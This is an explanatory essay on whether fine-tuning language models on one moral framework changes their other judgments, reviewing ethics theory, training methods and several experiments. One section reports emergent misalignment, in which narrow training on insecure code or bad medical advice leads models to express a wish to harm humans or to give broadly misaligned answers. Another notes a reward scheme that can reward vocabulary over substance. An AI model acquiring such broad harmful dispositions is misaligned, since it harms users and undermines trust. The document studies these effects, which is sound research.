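# Spillover from fine-tuning a language model on one moral framework or moral stance

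## What are moral frameworks, and what counts as spillover?

Moral fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on examples of moral judgment. Researchers use it to make a model judge cases as a utilitarian or a Kantian would, or give more weight to a single concern such as care or authority. The examples usually come from one kind of case. Spillover is any resulting change in the model's answers on matters the examples did not cover, such as other moral cases, other values, political questions or requests for help with something harmful.

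A moral framework is a general theory of what makes acts right, so someone who learns one from a few cases should apply it to new cases too. A moral stance is a position on one question, or the priority a person gives to one concern, without a general theory behind it.

### One case, three theories

In a case philosophers call Transplant, five people in a hospital will soon die unless each receives a new organ. Their surgeon is also treating a healthy patient whose body could supply all five organs. The choice has no other consequences. May the surgeon kill the healthy patient to save the five?

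The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines classic utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, summed over everyone, than any other act open to the agent. It treats utilitarianism as the standard example of a wider family of views on which only consequences matter. Five lives outweigh one, so the surgeon is obliged, not just allowed, to kill the healthy patient. Some utilitarians avoid this result by judging rules instead of single acts. If people generally accepted a rule that let doctors take organs from the unwilling, doctors would misjudge many cases and frightened patients would stay away from hospitals. The rule would do more harm than good, so a surgeon who follows it acts wrongly. Other utilitarians find this convoluted, because they don't see why other doctors' mistakes should make the act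 wrong for a surgeon who is certain of the facts. So two utilitarians can give opposite verdicts on Transplant.

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sets out two main grounds for this. One concerns the agent. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save others would be intending a death as a means, and nobody may intend an evil even for a good end. The other concerns the victim, who has a right not to be used merely as a means to other people's benefit without consent. This right also explains why most people accept turning a runaway trolley from five workers onto a side track where it will kill one. The five would survive even if the side track were empty, whereas the surgeon cannot save anyone without the healthy patient's body. Moderate deontologists don't treat the prohibition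 as absolute. They often forbid killing one person to save five but permit it to save a million, though they struggle to say where the line falls.

Virtue ethics starts from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue is a deep-seated disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways and for certain reasons. A virtue ethicist would therefore ask what a just and benevolent person would do in the surgeon's place. Virtue ethicists have mostly avoided such puzzles. According to *Virtue ethics and the trolley problem* (2023), they reject the universal rules that the puzzles are meant to test, and they think a choice between two fixed options reveals little about character. *The Trolley Problem* (2022), a short essay written from a virtue ethics perspective, does address a case similar to Transplant, in which pushing a big man off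 a footbridge would stop a trolley before it reached five people. It argues that pushing him would not occur to a virtuous person, who does not see other people as objects to use. The same answer seems to apply to the surgeon.

The deontologist and the virtue ethicist therefore agree on the verdict but disagree about the reason. This is a problem for anyone who trains a model on verdicts alone, because a long list of answers forbidding the surgeon to kill is consistent with a Kantian rule, a virtuous character, a rule-utilitarian calculation, or a habit of never approving of killing. These would lead to different verdicts in other cases.

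### Foundations and values

Most people hold no ethical theory, and psychologists have their own terms for what people care about. Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, sorts moral intuitions into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Some researchers call purity "sanctity", and later versions add liberty. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In a companion survey, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, they rate how wrong a particular act is. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives the examples of a girl who takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority) and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty).

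Schwartz values, named after the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, cover more than morality. The ten values form a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. People who prize one value tend to prize its neighbours and care less about those across the circle. For example, someone who ranks universalism (concern for all people and for nature) first will usually rank power low.

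Both schemes describe people and leave open who is right. A high authority score means that a person cares about obedience and respect, but it does not imply that disobedience is wrong or provide a method for deciding a case where authority conflicts with care. An ethical theory is an attempt to supply such a method, or at least a reason for preferring one answer. The schemes and the theories also group people differently, since a utilitarian and a Kantian might get identical care scores and still disagree about Transplant.

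### Two halves of utilitarianism

Psychologists long used trolley cases to measure how utilitarian a person is. People who approved of sacrificing one person to save several tended to score higher on psychopathy, which was surprising because utilitarianism demands equal concern for everyone. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) explains this result by dividing utilitarian attitudes into two kinds. Instrumental harm is the acceptance of harm to some people as a means to a greater benefit for others. Impartial beneficence means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, however distant the person. Trolley cases mostly measure the acceptance of instrumental harm.

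To measure impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, the team collected 94 statements, had 11 moral philosophers review them, and gave 960 people online a revised list of 77. They then used statistical analysis of the replies to narrow the list to nine statements, which make up the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements cover impartial beneficence, such as that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. Four cover instrumental harm, such as that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

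Among the public, the two attitudes were almost unrelated. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports a correlation of 0.04 among 960 people and 0.14 in a second sample of 282, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among 81 specialists in moral philosophy, over half of them graduate students, the correlation was 0.75. People who have studied utilitarianism evidently tend to accept or reject it whole. The figure for specialists is probably somewhat inflated, because the team deliberately recruited from institutes with strong utilitarian or anti-utilitarian leanings, and sampling two opposed camps produces a higher correlation than sampling philosophers at large.

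Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were not fully separate in the public either. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence judged trolley-style sacrifices somewhat less wrong (a correlation of −0.21, against −0.32 for instrumental harm). But support for instrumental harm had no detectable relation to how people answered dilemmas about helping strangers or animals against their own or their country's interests.

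If a language model's moral views are correlated in the way philosophers' views are, teaching it utilitarian verdicts on cases like Transplant should also change its answers about donating kidneys. If they are correlated in the way the public's views are, only its tolerance of harm should change. Both expectations are tentative, because a correlation across people does not establish what happens when one person changes their mind.

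### How fine-tuning works

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is after a given text. Fine-tuning changes these weights. The main methods differ in what they use to train the model.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainers want. For instance, the prompt might be the Transplant case, and the answer a paragraph explaining that the surgeon may not kill the patient, because the patient has not consented. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make each word of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the preceding words, by minimising −Σ log p(wₜ | prompt, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the t-th word of the answer.

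Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (a⁺) and one rejected (a⁻). Let p be the probability that the model gives an answer and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The algorithm computes a margin,

m = β [ log( p(a⁺) / p₀(a⁺) ) − log( p(a⁻) / p₀(a⁻) ) ],

and minimises −log σ(m), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Put plainly, the loss falls when the preferred answer gains ground on the rejected one. The method is indifferent to why the trainers preferred it. If the Kantian answers in the data also happen to be longer or more polite, the model may learn length and politeness along with the ethics.

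In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating supplied ones. A program or a second model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scorer checks only the final verdict, the model can use any reasoning to reach that verdict and get the same score.

All three methods can work through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a compact way of storing the change. Suppose one block of the model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes W, trains two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If the thin side is 16 numbers wide, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of W. The change is not confined to one topic, because the same altered weights process a question about Transplant and a question about income tax.

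Prompting does not change a model's weights. In moral conditioning, a user or developer puts an instruction such as "answer as a strict utilitarian" before the question, and the effect ends when the instruction is removed. If the prompted model gives utilitarian answers on taxation, it is following an instruction that covered taxation. Those answers show that the model knows what utilitarians tend to think, but not whether training it on dilemmas about surgeons and trolleys would change its answers on taxation. Only a change caused by such training would be spillover. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, without changing its weights.

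### Five steps away from the training data

Spillover can be near or far. For a model whose training data consist of verdicts on cases like Transplant, five steps of growing distance look like this:

| Step | Example | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same kind | Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | Dilemmas held back from training |
| A different moral domain | Disobeying a parent, or mocking one's own company | Moral Foundations Vignettes |
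| Abstract moral statements | Whether strangers' welfare matters as much as a relative's | Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, Moral Foundations Questionnaire |
| Political questions | Whether the rich should pay more tax | Political Compass Test |
| Requests for harmful help | Instructions for making a weapon | HarmBench |

The Political Compass Test is a 62-item questionnaire that scores answers on an economic left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests, with an automatic judge that classifies whether the model complied.

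The steps are ordered by subject matter, and a philosopher might order them differently. A consistent utilitarian derives the verdict on Transplant from equal concern for strangers, so a shift in that concern would follow from applying the theory correctly. The categories also overlap. One of the four instrumental-harm statements on the Oxford scale is about temporary political oppression, so it is partly a political item. The last step is probably the biggest, because the first four test what a model calls right, while HarmBench tests what it will do for a user.

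A change at any step counts as spillover from the moral content only if it appears in comparison with a suitable baseline. The minimum baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. A better one is a second copy fine-tuned on morally neutral text in the same format, because fine-tuning on almost anything can slightly change a model's answers.

### Where models start

Models already have moral leanings before such training. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can spare only one of two groups. Another model sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist and eight deontological types, giving a score from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). Models that reasoned before deciding averaged +0.052, close to an even split,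 although the paper's abstract describes this reasoning as leaning deontological. Models that decided first and explained afterwards averaged +0.230. Reasoning first also led models to save the larger group more often, but this is weak evidence of utilitarianism because none of the dilemmas requires using a person as a means, and many deontologists would also save the greater number. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when they were not. Ordinary training also shifts the balance. Of four models tested after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, three became more deontological, with scores falling by 0.05 to 0.15, while the smallest model's score rose by 0.07.

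Models start out more lopsided on moral foundations. Kirgis gave the 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. In people, this pattern is associated with liberal politics. For most of the companies, the larger and newer models differed more from the human average. Training such a model to value care strengthens an existing tendency, while training it to value authority works against one, so the two experiments may not be symmetrical even when their designs are.

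## Why might training on one moral judgment change others?

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on several thousand hospital triage cases. In a typical case, a clinic has one supply of a drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. The training answer is always the option with the greater total benefit. The researchers then ask the model about matters outside the hospital. Is it wrong to keep money you don't need when a charity could use it to help others? May the police torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds? Should the rich pay more tax? Finally, a user asks for help writing a fake bank email to steal a stranger's savings.

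The model's responses could change for at least four reasons. It may have learned a general principle and applied it. It may have moved towards other views that appear alongside the trained one in human writing. It may have taken on a persona, a recognisable character learned from text, along with that character's other opinions. Or it may have copied only surface habits of the training answers, such as their tone or their readiness to pick a side.

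| Route | Charity | Torture | Taxation | Help with the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Stronger duty to give | Acceptable if it saves enough lives | Higher, if the model thinks that raises total welfare | Refusal, unless the stated benefit outweighs the loss |
| Association in writing | Slightly stronger duty | Little change | Small change, direction unclear | No change |
| Persona: utilitarian philosopher | Much stronger duty | Acceptable in extreme cases | Probably higher | Refusal |
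| Persona: ruthless administrator | No stronger duty | Acceptable | Unclear | More willing |
| Surface habits | A firmer answer either way | A choice instead of a refusal to choose | A firmer answer either way | More willing, if training included no refusals |

### Learning the principle

A model that had learned to maximise total benefit could apply that rule to all four questions. It would favour giving spare money to a poor stranger, who benefits more from it than the owner does, and torturing one person to prevent hundreds of deaths. The rule usually favours taxing the rich too, because an extra dollar matters less to a millionaire, but a model that expected high taxes to shrink the economy could reach the opposite answer. The theft does more harm than good, so the model should refuse to help with it. But if the user adds that the money will pay for an operation to save a child, a consistent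 utilitarian has to consider helping.

If fine-tuning changes other judgments by teaching the model to weigh benefits, its answers should depend on how much is at stake. If its answers support torture equally whether a bomb would kill two people or two thousand, the model is probably not weighing benefits.

However, the triage cases don't single out this principle, since many deontologists would also treat the five. The same answers fit the rule "help the greater number when you are only sharing out help", which does not license torture, and the rule "follow the norms of emergency medicine", which has no bearing on torture or taxes. If the model's view of torture doesn't change, it may still have learned a narrower principle. Adding cases like Transplant to the training data would help narrow down the principle, because the rules give different verdicts there.

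### Views that go together in writing

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of human text, in which opinions are correlated. If people who express one opinion also tend to express another, the weights that make the first likely may also make the second likely. Training the model on the first opinion could then make the second more likely, even without the model reasoning from one to the other.

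Moral and political views are linked. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found in four studies that liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives relied more evenly on all five moral foundations. One study had 2,212 participants in the United States, most of whom rated their agreement with moral statements. The standardised effect of being more conservative was −0.32 for care and −0.43 for fairness, but +0.67 for loyalty, +0.62 for authority and +0.57 for purity. A quarter of the statements were about government policy, which probably makes the link look stronger than it would be for purely moral questions.

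Another study is closer to a model's situation because it used texts instead of questionnaires. Graham and colleagues counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. Words about authority made up 0.98 per cent of the Baptist sermons and 0.46 per cent of the Unitarian ones. Words about harm and care made up 0.26 per cent of the Baptist sermons and 0.44 per cent of the Unitarian ones. The Unitarians used loyalty words more often, contrary to the prediction. Raters who read the most influential words in context found that Unitarians often used words such as "individual" to reject group loyalty. A language model learns from whole passages, so it can pick up such differences that a word count misses.

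The link between moral judgments and politics is much weaker for concrete cases. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations* reports a survey in which British and American respondents read pairs of short vignettes and chose the worse violation. The rankings of people on the left and the right correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. When Americans compared abstract statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the correlation was only 0.37. As training data, verdicts about particular cases should therefore carry less political information than declarations that authority or care matters.

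Researchers also disagree about what causes the link. Moral foundations theory treats moral intuitions as the source of political views. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith tested this in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019) with surveys that followed the same people over time. The samples included more than a thousand participants in an American election study, over 400 Australians and several hundred Americans recruited online, according to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals*. Political attitudes were stable, and the surveys provided some evidence that these attitudes predicted moral foundations better than the reverse. People may therefore adjust what they call moral to suit their politics. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) offers another explanation, based on twelve studies. Liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially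 vulnerable to harm, and this disagreement usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did.

A model can learn an association from text whichever way the causation runs, so the route could exist whichever side of this dispute is right. But the answer affects which training examples would cause spillover. If beliefs about victims matter most, triage cases with anonymous patients should have little political effect, while cases about migrants or police officers might have more.

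For the triage model, this route predicts only small changes. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that economically conservative people scored slightly lower on impartial beneficence (a correlation of −0.12) and slightly higher on instrumental harm (0.18). The model should therefore drift towards charity and higher taxes if triage answers resemble impartial beneficence in human writing, or towards accepting torture and lower taxes if they resemble instrumental harm. Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm should rise together only if the model's views are correlated in the way philosophers' views are, rather than the public's. This is possible because philosophers probably write a large share of the text about maximising benefit.

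### Taking on a character

The persona route could produce larger changes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, even in ways the example did not cover.

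A strict version of this idea treats training examples as evidence about the character. Let h be a possible character, and let the data be prompts x₁ … xₙ with answers y₁ … yₙ. Then

P(h | data) ∝ P(h) × P(y₁ | x₁, h) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, h).

Suppose a ruthless administrator would choose the greater total benefit in 95 per cent of the triage cases and a kindly doctor in 80 per cent. Twenty answers that choose the greater benefit multiply the odds of the administrator over the doctor by (0.95 / 0.80)²⁰, or about 31. If both would always give the same answer, the odds do not change. Easy cases, in which almost anyone would choose the greater benefit, should therefore cause less spillover than contested ones. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong for the evidence, so the arithmetic is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

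Much of their evidence comes from emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In one case, researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and its responses began to express a desire to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, gave the number of US states as 38. No moral or logical principle connects bird names to the number of states, but a nineteenth-century writer would have used those names and given that number.

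How far the effects of training spread also depends on the prompts. When researchers kept the insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it explicitly, the broad misalignment disappeared. On the persona account, bad code may be a sign of malice when nobody asked for it, but not when the writer is following instructions. Likewise, if every triage prompt includes the instruction "apply the hospital's rule for saving the most lives", the answers show obedience to the rule and reveal little about the character's own ethics, so training on them should affect other moral judgments less.

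Spillover may also depend on what a model has already learned about a character. In the discussion of *The persona selection model* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter describes a model trained on documents about an assistant named John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. Citing Li and colleagues (2026), the commenter says that if further training teaches the model to like the beach, it also becomes more likely to say that it likes football and Renaissance art. A similar experiment could use two copies of the triage model. One would first read that the assistant saves the greater number because everyone's welfare counts equally, and the other that it does so because hospital policy requires it. Both would then train on identical answers. If the explanation affects what spreads, the first copy's views on charity should change more. John's tastes are not reasons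 for one another, though, so the example only supports the idea that a prior description can link traits. It doesn't show whether a model would treat one trait as the justification for another.

The persona route's predictions depend on which character the triage answers suggest. A utilitarian philosopher would demand more charity and might accept torture in an extreme case, but would refuse to help with the theft. A ruthless administrator might accept torture and help the thief without caring about charity. An emergency doctor might hold ordinary views on everything outside the hospital. This is a weakness because someone who chooses the character after seeing the results can explain nearly any pattern. A better test fixes the characters in advance, as the experiment with distinct ethical personas does when training on refusals.

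Even if training completely changed the model's character, its response to the thief might not change. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that some later training adds something like a content filter, which blocks certain outputs whatever character the model is simulating. They also report that models with this training strongly resist writing certain very dangerous material, even outside conversations with a user. If refusals work partly like a filter, a model could come to approve of a crime in theory and still decline to help with it.

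A commenter in the discussion of *The persona selection model* objected that the account could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had caused no wider harm, supporters could have said that the model had correctly inferred a careless programmer. A co-author replied that many of the flaws in the data look too blatant for ordinary carelessness. He added that the account predicts only that malicious behaviour will be more common than in the original model, even if it remains rare. The commenter was not persuaded about the code but conceded that the bird example was harder to explain away. The point about comparing rates seems right to me as a matter of probability, but it does not meet the commenter's request for predictions made in advance.

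### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

The persona account does not by itself explain why training causes the broader change. A model trained only on triage could learn to maximise benefit in triage without changing its other judgments.

Researchers found a partial answer by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the general misalignment still appeared. At a twelfth, the misalignment disappeared, but so did nearly all the bad medical advice.

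The researchers did produce a narrowly misaligned model by penalising changes from the original model's word probabilities on non-medical questions. It gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. But the broadly misaligned model fitted the medical training examples better with a smaller change to the weights, and random disturbances to those weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

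One hypothesis is that a narrow model must determine whether each question is medical, and training heavily penalizes rare mistakes in doing so. The distinction can be uncertain, as with a question about jaw pain, which might be medical or dental. The loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In an invented example, a broad model gives every desired answer a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.22. A narrow model gives 0.90 in 95 per cent of cases, but in the other 5 per cent it misjudges the topic and gives only 0.01. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.33.

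Commenters objected that this explanation assumes what it should explain. "Be bad" is simpler than "be bad about medicine" only if the model already has a single compact way of being bad that covers both medical advice and political opinions. It might have one because characters in human writing tend to do many bad things or none, so a model learns to represent bad behaviors together. That is plausible, but it relies on associations and personas again, so the efficiency of the broad change cannot be independent evidence for either.

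The objection is more serious for moral training. A villain is a familiar character type, but it is less clear that a model has an equally compact way to "be utilitarian". Triage is an established practice with its own rules, and many doctors who save the greater number in an emergency never apply that rule to torture or taxation. The narrow lesson about triage might therefore be simpler to learn than a general utilitarian one. If so, a model could learn it without much spillover, and the results for bad medical advice would be a poor guide to the effects of moral fine-tuning.

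### Copying surface habits

The training answers share features unrelated to ethics. For example, they might always pick an option, count the people affected and avoid expressing doubt. A model that learned these habits could give a confident answer about tax where it once listed arguments on both sides, and a researcher might mistake this for a new political opinion.

Such habits can override what a model appears to know. Marks and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 working out that 3 + 5 = 8, answering that this was incorrect, and then correcting itself. They attribute the error to a strong bias towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. A habit of saying "yes" would similarly distort a model's answers to a moral questionnaire. Reversing the questions can reveal this habit, because a model with a real opinion should not agree both that the rich should pay more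 tax and that they should pay less.

This problem especially affects the request for help with the theft. If every training example answers the user, the model may become more willing to answer any request, including a criminal one. That would count as spillover, but it would not show that utilitarian ethics makes a model more willing to help criminals.

Researchers could separate habit from moral content by training a comparison model on the same triage cases, with answers that have the same length and tone but always treat whoever arrived first. If both models become more willing to help the thief, the shared format is the likelier cause. If only the model trained to maximise benefit changes its view of charity, the moral content probably matters. Researchers could then vary the number of lives or the amount of money to test whether that model is applying a principle or repeating the opinions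 of a familiar character.

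## Does a trained framework carry over to new moral cases?

The simplest test of spillover is to train a model on some dilemmas and then give it others. Early work on moral training did not run this test for a single moral theory. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model first released in 2021 and trained on about 1.7 million crowdworker judgments of everyday acts, such as skipping work to visit a museum. The developers then trained it on 100 examples from each of five categories: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. This tested how well Delphi could learn each category from a few examples, but not whether learning utilitarian answers changed its other answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, notes that most of the crowdworkers were educated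 people in the United States. Critics objected to treating a model of their opinions as a source of moral judgment.

### Training a utilitarian and a deontologist

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained separate copies of one model to judge as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would. They started with 680 dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection. Each offers two actions, and human annotators had disagreed about which was better. In one, you are in a war zone and must choose whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will.

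Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma once under each theory and picked an action. It chose to kill the soldier under utilitarianism and refused under deontology and virtue ethics. These choices became the answer key, so the training could only teach Claude's understanding of each theory. An and Du then kept the 171 dilemmas on which Claude's choice was not the same under all three theories. They trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50.

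The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model with four billion weights. A short round of supervised fine-tuning, with equal numbers of examples from each theory, taught it to write out its reasoning before choosing. Reinforcement learning followed, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each dilemma the model wrote four answers and a program gave each one a reward r. The standard form of the method then computes

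A = (r − average reward of the four) / (standard deviation of the four),

and makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action in the answer key, lost 1 point for choosing the other action and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list of terms typical of the theory, up to a maximum of 2. A wrong choice full of utilitarian vocabulary therefore earned at most 1 point, while a right choice with none earned 3. An and Du conclude that the model could not gain by using utilitarian language while making a non-utilitarian choice. This is true, but the method compares answers only within a group of four. When all four give the right action, their scores differ only by vocabulary, so the training rewards the model only for its choice of words.

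The test prompt told the model to consider the situation and choose the most appropriate action, without mentioning any theory.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and was highest at the end of training, after 150 steps. The deontological score rose by 0.450, peaked at step 75 and then fell. Virtue training never raised the virtue score above its starting point. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so more training added little, but a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve. The score may also have failed to rise because the points for choosing correctly depend only on the verdict, and virtue ethics and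 deontology often give the same verdict, as they do for Transplant and the wounded soldier.

### What a score of 0.964 means

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96.4 per cent of cases. An and Du first compute s, the share of cases in which the model chose the action that a theory favours. They then turn the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score(utilitarian) = exp(s_util / τ) / [ exp(s_util / τ) + exp(s_deont / τ) + exp(s_virtue / τ) ].

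The temperature τ controls how much the formula exaggerates differences between the shares. The paper does not state its value, but it cannot be 1, because then even a model that always made the utilitarian choice and never one that another theory favoured would score only 0.576.

Suppose τ was 0.1. A model that chose the utilitarian action in 80 per cent of cases, the deontological action in 38 per cent and the virtue action in 42 per cent would get the reported scores of 0.964, 0.014 and 0.022. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the same action is often right under two theories. Shares of 60, 18 and 22 per cent would produce the same scores, since the formula depends only on the gaps between the shares.

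The reported scores limit how large the gaps can be. The utilitarian model's lead over deontology was τ × log(0.964 / 0.014), or 4.23τ. A lead cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so τ was at most about 0.24. If An and Du used the same τ throughout, the deontological model chose the deontological action at most 21 points more often than the utilitarian action, or about 11 cases out of 50. If τ was 0.1, the lead was 9 points, or four or five cases. Chance could produce a lead of that size, especially because An and Du report the best score reached during training on these same 50 cases. The deontological model's lead over virtue ethics was more than twice as large, so the model had at least moved away from the untrained model's leaning.

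The utilitarian result is stronger, because that model's lead over the nearest rival theory was about four times the deontological model's, whatever τ was. But if τ was very low, even this lead would be small, and we can't tell how large it was without the plain shares.

### How new were the new cases?

An and Du tested the model on 50 new dilemmas from the same collection as the training dilemmas, in the same format and with the same choice between two actions. They split the collection by position in the list, not by topic, so similar dilemmas could appear in both the training and test sets. They describe the test as out-of-distribution, meaning that the test cases differ in kind from the training cases, but it measures spillover only between similar cases, such as from one war-zone or hospital dilemma to another.

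A model could also learn a shortcut from this collection. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use the same 680 dilemmas and explain that each one challenges a common moral rule, such as "do not kill". One of the two actions breaks the rule. A model might therefore imitate a utilitarian by learning to break rules, and a deontologist by learning to keep them, without weighing benefits or considering anyone's rights.

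This matters for behavior further from the training data, because a model that has learned to break rules might lie to avoid a bus fare as readily as to save a life. MoralReason does not vary the stakes or include dilemmas in which breaking the rule does more harm than good, so it does not test for this. It also has no questions about charity, politics or harmful requests, so it does not show whether the utilitarian model's other values changed.

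### From one game to other games

Games let researchers define a moral reward precisely, without using another model to judge what is ethical. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

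The deontological reward penalised the model for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. This penalty represented a duty not to betray a cooperator, regardless of how many points were at stake. The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other two-player games and found that some of the moral strategies carried over. However, the utilitarian model's strategy was to cooperate every time. With the points above, cooperating always gives the higher total in the training game. It produces 6 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 if the other player defects, so the model could choose correctly without adding up the points. But always cooperating is the wrong strategy for a utilitarian in a game where joint defection produces the highest total.

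Other checks suggest that the models learned something narrower than a theory. All the games used the same prompt format, and the models' choices drifted towards random when the prompt left out the payoffs. A model could also look cooperative because it had learned to pick an action by its position in the prompt. An and Du criticise the experiment because its training and test games were similar, but the same criticism applies to their own 50 dilemmas.

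*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, reports transfer to situations less like the training. The researchers trained models with moral rewards on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. In unrelated interactive environments, the models' harmful actions then fell by up to 35 per cent. This worked only with repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. The effects of training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind that Tennant and colleagues used, did not transfer.

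This may be because two players can settle into copying each other, while a public goods game requires a player to consider a whole group. Transfer also depended on matching the difficulty of the games to the model's ability. The 35 per cent reduction was the largest, so the typical effect was probably smaller. Even so, this transfer is better evidence of a general disposition than success in another game with the same layout, because the model could not reuse a familiar prompt format.

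### From bioethics to fishing quotas

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety tested whether training a model on good answers about one moral topic improves its answers about another. The students asked GPT-4o for 50 questions about medical ethics and expanded them into 6,000 variations. One was whether hospitals should offer expensive heart surgery when routine preventive care lacks funding. GPT-4o then answered each question following the four principles of bioethics: respect for patients' choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The students fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about one billion weights, on these answers.

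The students tested the original and fine-tuned models on 50 questions about environmental policy. GPT-4o graded each answer's alignment with human values from 0 to 100. The average was 77.6 for the original model and 82.4 for the fine-tuned one. Coherence rose from 81.8 to 84.9. The students call this emergent alignment, meaning broadly better behaviour after training on a narrow set of good examples.

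The result is very preliminary. GPT-4o wrote the training questions and answers, wrote the test questions, and graded the results, so the fine-tuned model may have scored higher partly because it sounded more like its grader. The students calculated narrow margins of error by repeating GPT-4o's judgments, which reduces noise from the grader but doesn't show how much the result would change with other questions or another training run. An earlier attempt with about 600 examples failed.

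The students' example also suggests a change in style. They asked whether governments should enforce fishing quotas even if communities lose their livelihoods. The original model listed arguments on both sides, including one that appeared as both an advantage and a disadvantage. The fine-tuned model gave a shorter answer, arguing that any quotas should aim to protect livelihoods. GPT-4o gave the original answer a 75 and the new one an 85. The new answer may well be better, but a habit of answering directly would explain it as well as any principle from medical ethics would.

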